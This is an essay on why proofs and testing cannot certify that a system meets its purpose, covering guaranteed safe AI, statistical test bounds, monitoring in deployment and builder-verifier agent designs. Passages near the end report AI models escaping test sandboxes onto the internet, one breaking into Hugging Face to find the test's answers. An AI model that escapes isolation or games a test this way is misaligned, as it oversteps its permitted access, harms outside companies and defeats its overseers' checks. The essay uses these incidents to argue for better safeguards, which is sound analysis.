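A mathematical proof can cover every case at once, which testing can rarely do. But *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, explained why a developer who has proved that a system meets its specification still has much to validate.

### What a proof establishes

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States after its radar signals reflected off the risen moon. The people who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

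Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would probably not have helped. A proof of correctness shows that any machine that follows the program's steps will produce the result described in the specification. But engineers base both the program and the specification on the same model of the world, and the model used at Thule left out the moon.

The specification can also be wrong in simpler ways. Suppose it requires two numbers whose product is a given number. A programmer proves that a program meets this specification, enters 14 and expects 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14. The programmer changes the specification to rule out 1, proves that a new version of the program meets it, and gets −1 and −14. Both proofs are sound, but both specifications leave out something the programmer wanted.

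Smith thought computer scientists should call such results "relative consistency" instead of correctness, because they show only that two descriptions agree. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", as quoted by egdaylight. A simulation has the same limit because its designers also build it from a model, and if they had left the moon out of a simulated sky, it would not have set off the alarm.

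Proofs are still useful. Smith points out that programmers find many mistakes while trying to write one, because they have to state their model explicitly. In 1985, researchers could write proofs for programs of up to several hundred lines. Since then, engineers have proved important properties of real systems, including seL4, the core of an operating system. If the proof checker is sound, such a proof closes the evaluation gap for the properties it covers, but it leaves the requirement and environment gaps open.

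### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to bring the outside world into the proof. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes what would happen if the AI system produced a given output.
- A safety specification describes which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the system's behaviour satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

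For example, an AI system that runs a power grid might propose to switch off a line for repairs. The world model would predict the current in the remaining lines, and the specification would set a limit for each. The command would go out only if the verifier could prove that no line would exceed its limit, or that the chance of one doing so was below an agreed figure. Because the verifier can check each command separately, nobody has to understand the AI system's weights.

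Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At the lowest level, developers have no explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the training data. Higher levels include trained simulators that nobody can inspect, then models that experts have fully audited, and then models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. They rank specifications in a similar way. The top level is a specification that covers everything people might want in every context. It would close the requirement gap completely, but nobody knows how to write one.

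The world model can be wrong, and the proposal allows for this. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, then the system will satisfy its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the grid controller makes one decision a second and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability is then 92% for a day and about 7% for 30 days. The true probability could be much higher, since an error in the model may not cause harm, but the proof would give little assurance over the longer period. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion. The proof can't establish that ε is that small, because ε describes how well the model matches the world.

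Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing library, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the proposal only shifts the problem to the world model, which someone still has to show is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. He is especially sceptical of a proposal to require proof that each sequence made by a DNA synthesis machine is safe for humans, because biologists don't know what much of the material in a human body does.

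*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be reliable without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is imprecise, but engineers can base a proof on it if it is always right. The paper suggests that researchers could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole body. They would check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Because this test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

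The virus example also supports the critics. The test is safe only if biologists know all the relevant surface proteins and all the ways a virus can enter a cell, and they would need laboratory work to establish that. The test also covers only infection, but a DNA sequence could do harm in other ways, such as by carrying the instructions for a toxin.

A better reply is that the system can have a fallback. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, trusted controller waits. The verifier has to prove only that the simple controller could still return the system to safety over the next couple of steps, which is much easier than proving that the advanced controller always behaves well. A monitor also compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to the simple controller if they diverge. Zheng and colleagues put the same arrangement at the base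 of their design for vehicles and robots. A fallback works for a delivery robot that can stop, but is less helpful for an aircraft in mid-landing or a chatbot that has already given bad advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues are right that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that it helps to write them down. This narrows the environment gap if people then check the assumptions. But they concede in their reply that their approach suits some problems much better than others. They consider power grids and supply chains promising, and chatbots a poor fit because language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

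Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the idea with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In June 2025 it sought a single team to lead the machine learning work, with a budget of £18 million (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025). By November it had dropped that selection, and ARIA (2025) described a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance, including the verification of software and hardware. In 2026, ARIA said its first applications would probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. The change moves the programme towards areas where engineers already have good formal models, though it doesn't prove that the original plan was unworkable.

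Other researchers want AI agents to learn world models that a computer can analyse formally. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that measure how much error a simplified model introduces. These methods would help estimate ε, though presumably only for conditions like those the agent has encountered.

Writing the proof used to be most of the work in proving that a system meets its specification. AI systems have become much better at mathematics, partly because a computer can check their answers during training, so proofs should take less work to produce. The specifications and system models that a proof relies on still need experts and outside evidence. If they are wrong, the people who live with the system bear the risk, and a certificate may make those people less careful.

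### Why nobody can certify that the gaps are closed

Krentsel and colleagues give the following argument for why, in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either of these two gaps is closed:

1. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that the requirements permit exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept, in every relevant situation.
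2. They could try to record those people's judgement of every situation. But people often can't state a rule until they see it broken. A manager may realise that large refunds need approval only after an AI agent has paid one. Listing every situation would also take a complete description of the world.
3. They could instead build something that predicts people's judgements. But a predictor that matches every past judgement may still be wrong about a new case, and a predictor written by hand would have to simulate how people think and change their minds.
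4. To certify that the environment gap is closed, someone would have to show that the model of the environment includes every condition that could matter. Nobody can show this by reasoning within the model, because the question is what the model leaves out.
5. They could skip the model and test in the real world. But some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and others don't exist yet.
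6. They could write a fuller description of the world and prove that the system works under it. But that description is another model, so the same question returns.
7. Even a perfect match would not last, because people, equipment and attackers change, and the system itself may change how people behave.

Every way of checking a description against the world needs evidence that the description can't contain. This argument is convincing, but it only rules out certainty. The gaps could still be small, and people can reasonably rely on a system without being certain about it, as they do with bridges.

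Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception when both the purpose and the world have fixed limits. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. For every pair *x* and *y*, it must output

(*x* + *y*) mod 256

An adder for two 8-bit numbers may be required to start again from 0 after 255. If that is all anyone wants from the circuit, the requirement is complete, and an engineer can test all 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible input pairs. But these tests establish only that one property, and only if the circuit follows ideal digital logic. If someone also cares how fast the adder is, how much power it uses or whether it works in the cold, it may meet its specification and still fail its purpose.

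### Does it help to restrict the system?

Some useful systems are more like the adder than others. The first three rows below draw on Krentsel and colleagues, and the last two on the reply to critics of guaranteed safe AI.

| System | What limits its world | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The rules of a formal system | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind |
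| Digital chip | A defined set of instructions and signals | Heat, manufacturing variation, and anything the instructions leave out |
| Faster version of an existing program | The old program's behaviour, which serves as a reference | Inputs nobody compared, and faults in the old program |
| Power grid controller | Well-understood physics | Unusual weather, sabotage and human mistakes |
| Chatbot | Very little | Most of what people ask it and do with the answers |

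Smith made a similar distinction between "systematic" domains, such as warehouse stock, and those that depend on human intentions, such as negotiation.

Developers can move a system up this table by restricting it, but the restriction has to be enforceable. The adder has eight wires for each number, so nobody can give it a number longer than eight bits. A company can limit a refund agent almost as firmly with a line of ordinary code that blocks any payment above $100. A rule that a car may drive only on dry roads is weaker, because the car's software must first detect that a road is wet, and that software has its own environment gap.

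Restricting a system does much less to close the requirement gap. The algorithm that ranked patients by cost had a narrow task and still selected the wrong patients, though a narrow task does make it easier to ask the people affected what they need. Restriction also makes a system less useful to people whose cases fall outside the limits, such as a customer whose legitimate refund of $150 has to wait for a human.

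### How much testing is enough?

When nobody can prove that failures are impossible, developers can try to show that they are rare. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

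*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to automated cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least that safe, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

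Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. For a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers, the chance would be 5%. If one death occurs, the company needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing this, which would take the same fleet roughly 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a company's cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

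Fleets have grown since 2016. Driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour, the 2,895 Waymo cars in the school bus investigation would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 11 billion in about 17 years. The larger fleet makes the evidence easier to get, but the testing happens after release, while the cars carry passengers among the public.

Chatbots have the opposite problem, because conversations are plentiful but someone has to check them. Suppose a serious failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it:

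1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

If a chatbot fails in a particular way once in every 10 million conversations, its developer would need to test about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, its users would meet the failure about ten times a day. An automated grader could read the 30 million test conversations, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, people would have to look through about 3,000 false alarms to find about three real failures.

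The rule applies to proofs too. The grid controller needed a world model that was wrong at most once in about three billion steps. To establish that error rate from experience alone, engineers would have to compare the model with reality for about 300 years without finding an error.

### Do the trials resemble real use?

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet. Let *w* be the share of real use that the tests leave out entirely. The system might fail every time in that share, so the upper bound on its failure rate becomes

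(1 − *w*) × 3/*n* + *w*

Suppose a developer runs a million tests without a failure, but the tests leave out one in every thousand real uses. The bound is then about 1,003 failures per million uses, instead of 3. A second million tests of the same kind would lower it only to about 1,001. This is why more reads of the same kind would not have exposed the seed-only key-value store.

The trials must also be independent. Krentsel and colleagues report that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude models had got onto the internet and into real companies' systems. That is about one run in 47,000, but the rate can't be relied on elsewhere because a misconfigured testing environment caused the failures. The next 47,000 runs might include no such case if the environment is set up correctly, or a great many if it isn't.

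Finally, the system and its use must stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini states this assumption in a comment on Kalra and Paddock's argument, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A company that updates its software every month can't simply add up its miles over 12 years. Other drivers may also change, for instance by driving more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them.

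Engineers can get stronger results from fewer tests if they know something about how the system works. If two separate detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. A few thousand tests of each could then support a claim that would otherwise take millions. But this calculation is wrong if their misses are related. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs tended to fail in the same cases. Two detectors trained on the same photographs may well do the same.

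More testing mainly narrows the evaluation gap. It narrows the environment gap only when the new tests include conditions the old ones lacked, and it doesn't narrow the requirement gap if the scoring stays the same. It takes the developer time and computing power. Before release, testing puts few outsiders at risk unless it takes place on public roads or on systems connected to the internet. After release, users are exposed to any faults the tests missed.

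### Watching the system in use

Smith observed that people usually accept a program because it has worked well for some time where they use it. The methods below let developers gather that kind of evidence while limiting the damage from failures.

| Method | Gap it narrows | Main cost | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation: the new system receives real inputs, but nobody acts on its outputs | Environment | Running two systems | Almost nobody, apart from risks to privacy |
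| Gradual release: a small group gets the system first | Both, if developers measure the right things | Delay | The first users |
| Monitoring of assumptions: software checks whether conditions have changed | Mainly environment | False alarms, and staff to respond | Users, until someone responds |
| Incident reports: people report harm or near misses | Both | Investigation | People already affected |
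| Field trial: researchers measure what happens to people who use the system | Both | Often years of work | Participants, ideally with their consent |

Shadow operation is the safest way to test a system on real inputs, and hospitals used it when they ran a sepsis alarm without showing staff the alerts. But because nobody sees the output, it can't show how people would react, such as whether nurses would ignore the alarm or users would follow a chatbot's advice. Replaying past conversations has the same weakness.

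Gradual release does reveal reactions, but it exposes people to the failures it is meant to find. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3/*p* uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability *p*. The expected number of failures over that many uses is *p* × 3/*p* = 3. A developer who stops at the first failure may harm only one person, but that requires noticing it at once. This doesn't matter for a spelling mistake, but a fatal drug dose is too serious to discover this way. Gradual release also works poorly for slow harms, because the system may reach everyone before the first users notice anything wrong.

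The first users don't necessarily gain the most from taking the risk. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that putting imperfect cars on the road could help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry. The people hurt early on would not be the people saved later, so a forecast of total lives saved doesn't show whether early deployment is fair.

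Monitoring works best when developers have written down their assumptions. Krentsel and colleagues want a monitor for each important assumption that software can check, with a response decided in advance, such as stopping a release or returning to the old version. A refund agent that has handled thousands of payments below $100 should ask a person before making its first payment above $1,000. Such a monitor can catch a false assumption before anyone is harmed. But if engineers derive all their monitors from the same incomplete documents, none will cover the assumptions those documents leave out. Operators therefore also need independent measurements, and people who can report something that nobody thought to measure.

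Incident reports can reveal such surprises if someone notices the harm and reports it honestly. They rarely include the number of uses that went well, so they are better for discovering a problem than for estimating its rate. Field trials can be used for both purposes. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI evaluation programme with three levels: model testing, red-teaming and field testing, in which people use a system much as they normally would. The Swedish trial of breast cancer screening went further by comparing patients' outcomes with and without AI. A trial on that scale makes sense for a screening programme that will run for years, but a chatbot might go through several versions before the results came in.

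### Revising more than the program

Observation helps only if someone acts on it. Krentsel and colleagues describe an outer loop around the usual cycle of writing and testing. When evidence casts doubt on a system, the people responsible for it should:

1. Preserve what they need to reproduce the behaviour.
2. Work out whether the fault lies in the program, the requirements, the model of the environment, the tests or the safeguards.
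3. Revise whichever of these was at fault.
4. Write and test the program again.
5. Release it gradually, with conditions for stopping and a tested way to go back.

The second step makes this different from ordinary bug fixing. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw in its isolated environment and reached the internet. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Engineers could have repaired the flaw and run the test again. Krentsel and colleagues trace the incident to a rule that didn't say the answers had to come from inside the test environment, and to an assumption that the environment was sealed. They recommend checking the isolation before each test and blocking outside connections unless someone has allowed them. Those changes would also help against other unknown flaws.

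The loop can add a new rule after each incident, and these rules may conflict or go out of date. For example, if engineers double a waiting time because another service is slow, they should undo the change when that service improves. Somebody has to remember why each rule exists, and agents can propose new rules faster than people can check them.

### Dividing the responsibility

Sion and April propose a division of labour for software that AI agents write. A builder agent writes the program, a separate verifier looks for faults, and a human decides what the software must demonstrate and whether to release it. They assign each gap to someone:

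| Gap | Who or what handles it |
|---|---|
| Between what people want and the specification | The human, helped by questions from the verifier |
| Between the specification and the program | The verifier |
| Between the tests the builder can see and the specification | Tests that the builder never sees |
| Between the assumed environment and real use | Evidence from use, which leads to new demands |

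The human's main tool is a "Verification Contract", approved before any code exists. For a document service, it might state that no user can receive another user's documents, and require tests with random sequences of requests as evidence. It also lists open questions, such as whether an administrator may read everything. The verifier tells the builder which input caused a failure but withholds the test itself, so the builder can't write code just to pass it. The verifier doesn't repair the program, because it would then be checking its own work.

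Sion and April tested part of this on three small services. They planted 46 faults in correct versions of the software and checked whether the agents' tests detected them. The builder's tests caught 85.1%, averaged over five runs. A verifier using the same model but starting without the builder's conversation caught 95.4%. A verifier using another company's model caught 85.1%, but this compares only one pair of models, and that model may have been weaker at the task.

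Besides using more computing, the extra checking raised false alarms. The builder's 15 programs were all correct, but the verifier's tests would have blocked 14 of them if the developers had followed the results automatically. The main cause was the researchers' own testing software, which ran some tests wrongly. After they fixed the software, the tests would still have blocked eight programs. A person therefore has to judge disputed results, which takes some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

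The experiment covered only the verifier's share of the work. The agents received a finished specification, with no contract for a human to approve and no real users. The early stage of checking, before the verifier saw the code, produced at least one question about the specification in 91% of runs. But no agent in any run asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which is Sion and April's example of an open question.
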